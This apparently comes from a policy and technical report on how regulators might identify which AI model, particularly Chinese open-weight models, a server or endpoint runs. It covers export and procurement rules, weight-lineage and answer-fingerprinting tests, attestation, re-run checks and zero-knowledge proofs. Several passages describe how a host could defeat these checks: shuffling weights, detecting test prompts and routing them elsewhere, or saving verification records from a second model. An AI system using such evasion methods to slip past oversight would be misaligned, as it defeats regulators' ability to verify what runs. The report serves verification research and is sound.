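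These rules have no computing threshold, so even one copy of a model on a laptop could violate them. They also give suppliers a reason to find out where their models came from. If the domestic host wanted to sell an AI service to the Defense Department, a contracting officer could ask it to state in writing which model the service used. If the host answered falsely, it could lose its contract and face penalties.

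Regulators learn much less from the bans about companies that sell nothing to the government. The domestic host could serve DeepSeek to hospitals and shops without filing anything. Device bans are also easier to apply to a recognizable app than to a set of weights. A state can block DeepSeek's app and website on its employees' phones, but they might still use a customer-service tool from an American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

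A ban on AI "developed by DeepSeek" should logically cover derivatives, such as a DeepSeek model that an American company has trained further and renamed, since most of the learning comes from the original. But the supplier may have bought the model from someone else and not know its history. Unless the agency can test the model, a written declaration is only as reliable as the supplier's records.

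### The EU's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself, mainly through its provider. For a general-purpose model such as Qwen, the provider is usually the company that develops it and offers it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, so Qwen's developer, Alibaba, can qualify without owning a server in Europe.

The EU AI Act requires model providers to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a genuinely free and open license are exempt from the first two duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and providers must notify the European Commission of models above that limit. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that amount by the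 estimate above, so it wouldn't have required notification on that basis.

None of these duties produces a list of the data centers running a model. If a French host downloads Hy4 and serves it unchanged, Tencent normally remains the model's provider. The host may have to tell users they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to identify the AI as Hy4. The EU's separate energy reports for data centers don't include model names either.

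A company that modifies a model can itself become a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this generally happens if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs, so most derivatives would not create a new provider. The host can also take on the provider's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, as Tencent did in its licenses for several earlier models.

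The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring a record of the model used. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on Qwen would have to record in its technical documentation that it used a third party's pretrained model, and describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run. Authorities could request this documentation, but they would first have to know about the bank's system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

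China has a more direct rule for public services. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public generally have to register it with the internet regulator, which publishes lists of approved services. An app built on another company's registered model must display the model's name and registration number. The regulator can therefore see which model a public app claims to use, but not which building runs it. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt. A similar American rule would make the domestic host name its Chinese model, but a bank running Qwen for its own staff would not have to disclose it.

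### The three customers under each rule

The table below applies each rule to the three example customers as if the proposals and the bill were in force and BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Rule | Domestic host | Chinese-owned customer | Domestic developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 remote access rule | Not identified | Not identified, because the chips are in the US | Not identified |
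| January 2026 chip rule | Not identified | Not identified, because nobody exported the chips to China | Not identified |
| January 2024 KYC proposal | Screened as American | Identified, with its owners | Screened as American |
| September 2024 cluster proposal | Not identified | Not identified for one server | Reported only if it trains above 10²⁶ operations |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not identified | Possibly, depending on BIS's rules | Not identified |
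| AI Diffusion Rule's weight control | Not identified | Not identified | Only if it sends very large closed weights abroad |
| Procurement bans | Only if it supplies a covered agency | Only if it supplies a covered agency | Only if it supplies a covered agency |
| EU AI Act | Usually not as a model provider | Usually not as a model provider | As a provider, if it offers its model in the EU |

The Chinese-owned customer would become much more visible to regulators if it moved its work to Japan and rented 800 H100s. If the domestic host did the same, it would still fall outside § 744.24 as long as it didn't serve Chinese companies.

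Changing the models would change almost nothing in the table. If the Chinese-owned customer replaced Qwen with gpt-oss, every chip and customer rule would apply as before. If the domestic developer quietly replaced its own model with Hy4, the cloud operator would still have an American customer with one server and nothing new to report. A government buyer might have a right to know about the switch, but unless the developer admitted it, the buyer would have to examine the model's files or test its answers to detect it.

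## Identifying a model by its files and its answers

An inspector who has a company's model files can compare them with files that developers have published. Without the files, the inspector can question the model and compare its answers with a known model's. Either approach can identify a model much more precisely than readings from the building or the chips, but the inspector first needs access to the files or to a service that runs the model.

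### Matching an exact copy

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, the most common such function. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file it hosts. If the domestic host let an inspector onto its server, the inspector could hash the weight files and compare the results with the published hashes for Tencent's Hy4. A full match would leave no reasonable doubt that the files were the same.

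The hash function mixes every bit of the file into the result, so flipping one bit of the file changes about half of the 256 output bits. If the host changed just one of Hy4's 770 billion weights by the smallest possible step, users would almost certainly never notice, but the new hash would look unrelated to the old one, and the inspector couldn't tell from it whether the model had anything to do with Tencent.

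Companies also change hashes without trying to hide anything. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and even saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, therefore reject hashes as a way to trace a model's ancestry. A regulator could collect the hashes of every published Qwen derivative but would still miss the unpublished ones. A matching file might also sit unused on a disk, though hardware-signed hashes of loaded software could show whether it had been loaded.

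### Finding a common ancestor in the weights

Developers start training from random numbers. Two companies that start separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they use the same architecture. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its parent. A simple measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, a and b:

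similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares two models by sampling weights at the same positions in both. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB. A copy of Mistral 7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines cosine similarity with three other measures and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

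For 13 models with documented parents, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. That is still a small test, because a tool that wrongly matched nearly 3% of unrelated pairs could get through 107 comparisons without a mistake. Such tools could fill large gaps in the public record. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face list no parent.

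A company that wants to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle its weights. Each feed-forward step passes numbers through a set of internal units, which can be reordered without changing the model's answers as long as the weights leading in and out are reordered to match. The weights then no longer line up with the parent's. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models, cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

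Their own method avoids this problem by multiplying the weights that lead out of the units by the weights that lead in:

M = W_out × W_in

The order of the units cancels out in the product. Independently trained models also tend to share one feature, because M partly resembles a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury subtract that shared part:

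R = M − (sum of M's diagonal ÷ d) × I

Here d is the number of rows in M. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices at each layer, averaged across layers.

Meta's Llama-2 7B scored 0.995 against its official chat version and 0.996 against Vicuna, another fine-tuned derivative. It scored only 0.336 against CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on programming code. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture, four of them Chinese, all scored 0.0004 or less. The test can therefore distinguish a model that reuses another's weights from one that reuses only its design. Regulators cannot make this distinction from a server's power or memory use. For example, SK Telecom's A.X K2 should test as unrelated to DeepSeek-V3 because the Korean company trained new weights.

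*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. It calculates the exact probability of seeing at least as much similarity as was observed if that were true. The tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

Weight tests can still miss a derivative. Thakur and Khoury's method only works on models with the same number of layers and the same width. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. Deliberate changes can also hide ancestry. In an experiment on very small networks, Thakur and Khoury lowered the lineage score to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by only 1.5%.

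Even a high similarity score may not settle whether one model was derived from another. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025 over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' attention weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Both companies are Chinese, so the model would be Chinese either way.

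### Testing the answers

An inspector who can't get the weights can buy access to the endpoint like any other customer. Two designs from 2024 shaped later work. *LLMmap* sends questions that bring out differences between models and uses a trained classifier to identify the model version. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts and tested whether their distribution matched that of answers from a reference copy. They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

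Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a cheaper test from a simple observation. Language models that have to pick a random number or color tend to favor certain options, and different models have different favorites. The null hypothesis is that, for every test question, the suspect endpoint gives each answer with the same probability as a trusted copy of the claimed model. The test works as follows:

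1. Write five questions, each with a short list of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colors.
2. Ask the trusted copy each question 1,000 times and store the counts.
3. Ask the suspect endpoint each question 50 times, for 250 requests in total.
4. For each question, calculate χ² = Σ(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count, across both endpoints and all answers. The expected counts assume that both endpoints have the same preferences.
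5. Convert each χ² into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.
6. Average tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the five questions to get T. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π.
7. Reject the null hypothesis if the combined p-value is 0.05 or less.

Suppose one question offers red, blue and green. The trusted copy picks them 700, 200 and 100 times, and the suspect picks them 20, 20 and 10 times. If both had the same preferences, the suspect's expected counts would be 34.3, 10.5 and 5.2. The difference gives a χ² of about 19.9 and a p-value of about 0.00005, which the procedure raises to its minimum of 0.0001. If the other four questions show no difference, with p-values of 0.5 each, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005, so the one revealing question is enough to reject the claim.

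Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including several from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi, each posing as each of the others. They examined four claimed models in more detail, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each. With only ten answers per question, accuracy fell to 97.8% for a DeepSeek model and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. A full audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The 99.5% figure is weak evidence about false alarms, because honest endpoints made up only one in sixteen of the cases behind it. They could have failed up to 8% of the time and the average would still have been at least 99.5%. The test's target false alarm rate is 5%, so a regulator that audited one honest endpoint at each of the 131 companies serving models on OpenRouter should expect about seven false alarms.

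### From checking a claim to finding a hidden model

This test suits a customer who wants to know whether a host serves the model it advertises. A regulator may instead suspect that the domestic developer is serving Hy4 while claiming to serve its own private model. Only the developer has a copy of the private model, so the regulator has no trusted reference for checking that claim.

The regulator could compare the endpoint with a reference copy of Hy4 instead. If the test found no difference, the answers would be consistent with Hy4, but that wouldn't prove the developer was using it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, similarly warns that passing Gao and colleagues' test does not certify that a service is honest.

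Miao and colleagues also choose among candidate models by calculating how likely the observed answers would be under each one and picking the best fit. In simulations that resampled stored answers, this method identified the right substitute 98% of the time with five answers per question, and every time with 30. However, like the traffic classifiers, it always picks a model from its list, even if the correct one isn't on it.

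Derivatives need a different comparison, since an inspector may have the parent model but not the fine-tuned version. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to two models and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test flags one model as a descendant of the other if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected derivative agrees with any of a set of unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the relationships it flagged were real, and it found 80–90% of all the real ones.

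*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) compared several methods for identifying a derivative model's parent, using 22 derivatives with up to 19 candidate parents each. *LLMmap* ranked the true parent first in 5 cases and Gao and colleagues' test did so in 14, though neither was designed for this task. Zeng and colleagues' method, which measures how the probabilities of multiple-choice answers shift when the question's wording changes slightly, got all 22 right. It requires 13,594 queries per model and an endpoint that returns the probability of every option, but many endpoints return only text.

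### How changes by the host affect each test

The table shows what researchers have measured when a host modifies a model or the way it serves it.

| Change | Exact hash | Weight similarity | Endpoint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No match | 0.98 in small models, 0.336 for CodeLlama (Thakur and Khoury) | 80–90% of derivatives found (Nikolić and colleagues) |
| Compression | No match | 0.999 at 6 to 8 bits in small models (Thakur and Khoury) | Compressed or watermarked copies told apart from the original 77% of the time, at the median (Gao and colleagues) |
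| System prompt | No effect | No effect | An unchanged DeepSeek model passed 0–1% of audits after moderate changes (Miao and colleagues) |
| Routing among models | Covers only the files examined | Covers only the files examined | Typical error of 6 percentage points in estimating a 50% share (Miao and colleagues) |

System prompts, which are text the host adds before the user's message, are a serious problem for endpoint tests. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions like "answer in lowercase" or asked for a particular output format. The DeepSeek model then failed at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, so the effect depends heavily on the model. A regulator could give the reference copy the same system prompt, but would first have to get it from the host.

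The software and hardware used to serve a model can also affect its answers. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that carefully chosen prompts can reveal which serving software and type of hardware an endpoint uses, because small numerical differences change some answers. An inspector would ideally run the reference copy on a similar setup.

Miao and colleagues simulated routing, in which a host sends a fixed share of requests to a second model. At an even split, their estimate of the share was typically off by 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. A real host could recognize the five test questions and send only those to an American model, so the inspector would never see the Chinese model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses similar attacks, including random substitution and evasion of known benchmarks.

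### When a derivative still counts as foreign

Even a perfect test of ancestry would not settle whether a foreign model still legally counts as foreign after an American company modifies it. The American company Perplexity made *R1 1776* by further training DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity tested the model with more than 1,000 examples on sensitive topics and reported that it matched the original in math and reasoning. Its weights descend from DeepSeek's, so the model's origin is China.

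A regulator concerned about censored answers might reasonably treat R1 1776 differently from the original. A regulator concerned about a hidden backdoor would have less reason to, because Perplexity's published tests looked for censorship and lost reasoning ability, not backdoors. Whether a derivative is foreign enough to matter can therefore depend on the rule.

Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, went much further in modifying a Chinese model. VentureBeat reported that Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said Cursor had accessed Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes two further stages: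 continued training, mostly on code, then reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced coding tasks and received rewards for good solutions. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, uses the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one when it uses more than a third of the original model's computing. Cursor used about nine times that threshold, yet Composer 2 still descends from Chinese weights.

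Through distillation, a model can gain abilities from another model without inheriting its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from random weights or from a third company's model. DeepSeek, for example, has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from R1. These models started with American weights but got much of their reasoning ability from a Chinese model.

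| Possible test for "foreign" | R1 1776 | Composer 2 | Llama trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trained the original weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese companies did most of the computing | Very probably | No, by Cursor's figure | Very probably not |
| A Chinese company trained it last | No | No | Yes |

Of these, only descent from the original weights can be checked by examining the weights. Determining the share of computing requires the companies' records, and the weights alone don't show who did the last training. That is a practical argument for defining origin by the original weights, although this definition would treat Composer 2 the same as a lightly edited copy of DeepSeek-R1. A law could exempt heavily retrained models, but officials would then have to rely on the developer's account of how much computing it used.

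Weight tests also can't detect distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, if the new model started from its own new weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, models trained this way had an average lineage score of 0.002, about the same as unrelated models.

Researchers are trying to detect distillation from a model's answers instead of its files. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found this quite difficult with the student alone, but easier with an earlier version of the student to compare it to. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tries to identify the teacher from texts by the student and candidate teachers.

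The developer of a teacher model can make its students easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the teacher's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on 40,000 texts from a watermarked teacher. Their detector flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher. This works only if the developer adds the watermark before anyone collects the outputs. A regulator looking for students of a Chinese model would probably also need that model's developer to help check for the watermark.

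### Where a suspect comes from

Outsiders connected Composer 2 with Kimi without needing a statistical test. According to VentureBeat, within hours of the launch a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and found Kimi's name in one of the requests. Outsiders could then ask Cursor and Moonshot about a specific claim. If Cursor had used a meaningless internal name, they would have needed another reason to suspect Kimi before they could choose it as a reference model for comparison.

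Testing every public service would be fairly cheap. Storing reference answers cost Miao and colleagues between $0.06 and $0.96 per model, so 1,000 candidates would cost less than $1,000 at those prices. The inspector could compare the same 250 answers from a suspect endpoint with every candidate's reference answers. Accuracy would probably be lower than in the simulations, which had 15 candidates, because many of the 1,000 would be closely related models. Gao and colleagues could distinguish almost every pair of different models they tried, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time.

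Regulators who tested endpoints still wouldn't know which buildings housed the servers. A company in Texas might pass requests to servers in another state or country, and the answers wouldn't reveal the address. An inspector who has only a building's address can't send it a prompt, because the building may contain hundreds of servers with separate owners, and many of those servers may accept requests only from their own company's staff.

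The domestic host is the easiest of the three example customers to test, because it sells public access and probably advertises the model's name. If the Chinese-owned customer uses its server only for internal work, an inspector has no public endpoint to query and would need the customer's cooperation or a legal order to see the files. The domestic developer has a public endpoint, but it could be running a heavily retrained Chinese model even if its answers match no known one. To find out, the inspector would have to compare the developer's secret weights with those of each model it may have been built from.

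## Proving to a regulator which model is running

The domestic developer has good reason to refuse to show an inspector its weights. Recent chips can instead sign a statement about which files a server has loaded, without revealing anything else on the server. But by default the same technology hides the customer's work from the cloud operator, which makes foreign models harder to find unless someone requires the signed statements.

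### How the chips protect a workload

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key the operator doesn't have. Nvidia brought this to its GPUs with the H100 generation but left many technical details unpublished. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the design by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

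To provide this protection, the GPU needs a CPU with similar features, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU and GPU encrypt the weights and prompts they send each other, since the operator could tap the connection between them. The GPU then decrypts the data inside its own memory, because it can only compute on unencrypted data.

Nvidia also burns a unique, permanent secret key into each GPU during manufacturing, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. The chip signs its reports with another key that traces back to the built-in one, and a chain of certificates lets outsiders check that the signature came from a genuine Nvidia chip.

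Engineers call this kind of signed report an attestation. It contains measurements, which are hashes of what the machine has loaded. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration. The CPU's report covers the software the virtual machine started with. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that this signed report also includes data supplied by the virtual machine's own software.

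None of these measurements automatically identifies the AI model. If a customer starts a virtual machine with general-purpose software and loads the weights afterwards, the measurements will be the same for Hy4 and gpt-oss. To prove which model it runs, the customer has to hash the weights and include the hash in the report.

### What the operator loses

Confidential computing prevents the operator of a virtual machine from searching the machine's memory for model weights. Nvidia also disables detailed GPU profiling in this mode to avoid leaking protected data, which leaves the operator with fewer monitoring tools.

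That protection used to slow servers enough to discourage many customers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares an eight-GPU B200 server with and without it. With the protection on, a well-configured server ran 1–3% slower, while standard software with poor settings ran 30–40% slower. MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model with 229 billion parameters, ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they say Nvidia found similarly small slowdowns.

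With overhead that low, the domestic host could easily offer confidential computing to reassure its own customers. The Chinese-owned customer might want it to keep an American operator from reading its data. Confidential computing hardly changes power use, so a meter would still show that the servers were busy. But as more customers turned the protection on, an operator could search fewer customers' memory for Chinese models.

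### One proof, step by step

Suppose a regulator requires the domestic host to prove which model answers requests at its endpoint, and the host runs Hy4. The proof could work like this:

1. The regulator, or an auditor it trusts, reviews the software that will load and serve the model. It records the software's hash.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine with that software, and the CPU measures the software as it loads.
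3. The software checks the GPU's signed report to confirm that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode.
4. The software reads Hy4's weight files, hashes each one and combines the results into a single digest. It then loads those weights and refuses to load any others.
5. The regulator sends a new random number. The software asks the CPU for a report that includes the following value:

   chosen data = hash(random number, weights digest, endpoint's public key)

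6. The CPU signs the report, and the host sends it to the regulator with the digest and the public key.
7. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the software measurement with the approved one. It recalculates the chosen data, then looks up the digest in a list of known models.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old report. The public key belongs to the encrypted connection that users make to the endpoint, so a user who sees the same key knows that the connection ends inside the protected machine. The software review matters most because a host that could write its own loader could load Hy4 and report the digest of gpt-oss, and the CPU would still sign the report.

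Hashing the weights doesn't slow down the host's answers, because the host needs to do it only once, when it loads them. Signing also adds little delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that measures the application as well as the CPU and GPU, which made attestation about 1% slower. However, the system's verification tool didn't recognize all the measurements from Nvidia's H200, and the researchers skipped the unknown ones. A regulator couldn't safely do that, so it would need a complete list of valid measurements from each chip maker.

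### What the signed hash proves

If every check succeeds, the regulator knows that a protected machine running approved software had loaded exactly the files that Tencent published. It learns this without seeing the host's customers, prompts or answers. The cloud operator doesn't have to inspect anything.

If the digest isn't on the regulator's list, the report would show only that the model isn't an exact copy of a listed one. This would be true of both a fine-tuned copy of Hy4 and a model that the domestic developer trained from scratch.

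The developer could prove more by running a lineage test inside the protected machine. An approved program would load the private model's weights and those of public models, measure how closely they are related, and put only the scores in the signed report. The regulator could then check whether the model was related to Qwen or DeepSeek without getting a copy of it. The test could still miss some derived models, such as those made by distillation or by adding layers.

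A valid report also doesn't show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out. The domestic host could send a genuine report from a server in another country.

The proof also requires a regulator to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD to protect their signing keys and build their chips correctly. Gu and colleagues found this hard to assess from outside because most of Nvidia's system is closed. They also cite a series of security flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. A compromised virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too, because it holds the data before the GPU receives it and controls the GPU's settings. The makers have to fix such flaws with updates, so a regulator should reject reports from machines with outdated firmware.

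Chip makers don't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about a curious cloud employee, but in colocation a regulator has to worry about the domestic host, which owns the server, can keep it in a locked cage for years, and has a reason to forge the report. The evidence is stronger when a cloud operator with no interest in the outcome controls the building.

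### Re-running a sample of answers

A verifier with a copy of the declared model can check whether the host is running it by repeating some of the host's work and comparing the results. This requires no special hardware. The results may not match exactly even if the host is running the declared model, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and sometimes the next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token.

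*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this noise by comparing only large numbers. Just before a language model picks a token, it calculates a list of several thousand internal values, and rounding affects the largest ones least. Every 32 tokens, the host saves the 128 largest values and their positions in a 258-byte record. The verifier runs the prompt and finished answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether the same values appear.

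The method allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. Honest runs differed in at most 28, even across different GPUs and software. When the host and verifier used different models, at least 125 differed. With a hidden system prompt, at least 67 differed. These tests covered four models from 8 to 70 billion parameters and produced no false positives or false negatives.

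Saving the records added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a check took 81 milliseconds. If the example server running Hy4 reached its theoretical maximum of 20,000 tokens per second, it would produce about 14 GB of records a day, which is easy to store.

Ong and colleagues say the method may miss slight fine-tuning. That would bother a customer who paid for the original model, but a regulator interested in origin may not mind, since a lightly fine-tuned Hy4 is still a Chinese model. More seriously, the record doesn't show how the host generated the answer. The host could generate it with Hy4, run the text through gpt-oss, and save the records from that second step. A host trying to save money wouldn't run both models, but one trying to deceive a regulator might.

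Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by checking the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. A common sampling method adds random noise, g, multiplied by a temperature setting, T, and picks the token with the highest total. If the host and verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same noise. The verifier then calculates:

gap = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[h] + T × g[h])

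Here v is the token the verifier would pick and h is the one the host picked. The gap is zero when the two match, as they did for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding causes small gaps, while a different model should cause many large ones.

The test could tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, with no extra work for the host. A switch from gpt-oss to Hy4 would change far more tokens than compression does, so it should be easier to catch. When the test allowed for several types of GPU and server set-up, it still caught large changes but sometimes missed very small ones in one Qwen model. A second version, which compares internal values as *TOPLOC* does, detected the same compression after only two tokens.

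A regulator doesn't need to check every answer. If the host uses an undeclared model for a share q of its requests, the chance of catching at least one in n random checks is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each check is reliable, the regulator needs 29 checks for a 95% chance of catching a host that cheats on 10% of requests, and 299 if the host cheats on 1%. A server can process finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so checking 1% of answers would add only about 0.2–0.3% to the total computing.

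Getting the inputs is harder. The verifier needs the weights, the full prompts and, for the token test, the random seed. The domestic developer won't want to share its weights, and a bank won't want to share its customers' questions. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a hash of its model and that an auditor send random test questions that look like ordinary use. This protects real users' prompts, but it works only for services that accept questions from outsiders. If the host instead chooses which records to hand over, it can leave out the requests that Hy4 answered.

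### Mathematical proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server show that it did a particular calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The server first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. Anyone can then check a proof that an answer came from those weights. The verifier doesn't need to trust a chip maker or have a copy of the model, but the method takes a lot of computing.

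In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The company suggests that FlashProve's proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Each proof is about 19 MB and, by default, covers only one token of an answer. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same text.

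*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that whole answers came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, using a single GPU. Proving a 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds, about 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents. That is about $16 per million tokens, while GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens. Sable doesn't fully hide the weights, but this isn't a problem for an open-weight model.

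Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while ordinary servers use numbers that they round as they go. Sable's version of Qwen picked the same next token as the normal one 86% of the time. A host would therefore have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to cover the model its users get.

Checking only random parts of the calculation takes much less computing time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a commitment to a 7-billion-parameter model's whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals sampled parts. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove the same model in full. Song's method combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and leaves the ordinary serving software unchanged, but a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter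 model took 450 seconds. At its default settings, it also accepts answers when slightly less than half of the computation is wrong.

For openly published weights, a regulator would usually do better to re-run a sample of requests than to require zero-knowledge proofs. Proving 1% of requests at 50 times the normal computation would increase total computing by 50%, while re-running them would add well under 1%. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for the domestic developer, whose weights the regulator can't have.

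### What companies can use now

| Method | What the verifier needs | Added cost for the host | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Chip makers' certificates | 1–3% if well configured | Commercial |
| Signed hash of the weights | Also approved software and a list of model hashes | One pass through the files at loading | At least one product |
| *TOPLOC* | Weights, prompts, answers and saved records | 0.26 ms per token | Open-source code |
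| *DiFR*'s token test | Weights, prompts, answers and random seed | None | Open-source code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | Roughly 40 to 90 times the model's own computing | Prototypes |

Customers can already buy confidential computing with attestation, but products that also cover the weights are harder to find. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, lists one, Tinfoil's Modelwrap. It ties the software measurement to a commitment to the weights, so the measurement identifies the model.

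Zero-knowledge proofs are less mature. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The start-up Attestable launched a service in 2026, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, outsiders couldn't reproduce its benchmarks as of August 12.

### Chips that report their location

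Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would set a requirement for chips' location rather than for identifying the model they run. The act is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. Negotiators included it in the annual defense bill they released on December 8, 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that they would probably pass the new export controls within days.

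An August 2025 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required every covered chip to allow location checks before export. A committee's March 2026 version is looser. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law's passage (quoted in Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department could choose the mechanism, with options including on-site audits, written statements from companies, and signals from the chip.

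With the last option, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and each reply includes a trip in both directions, so:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s.

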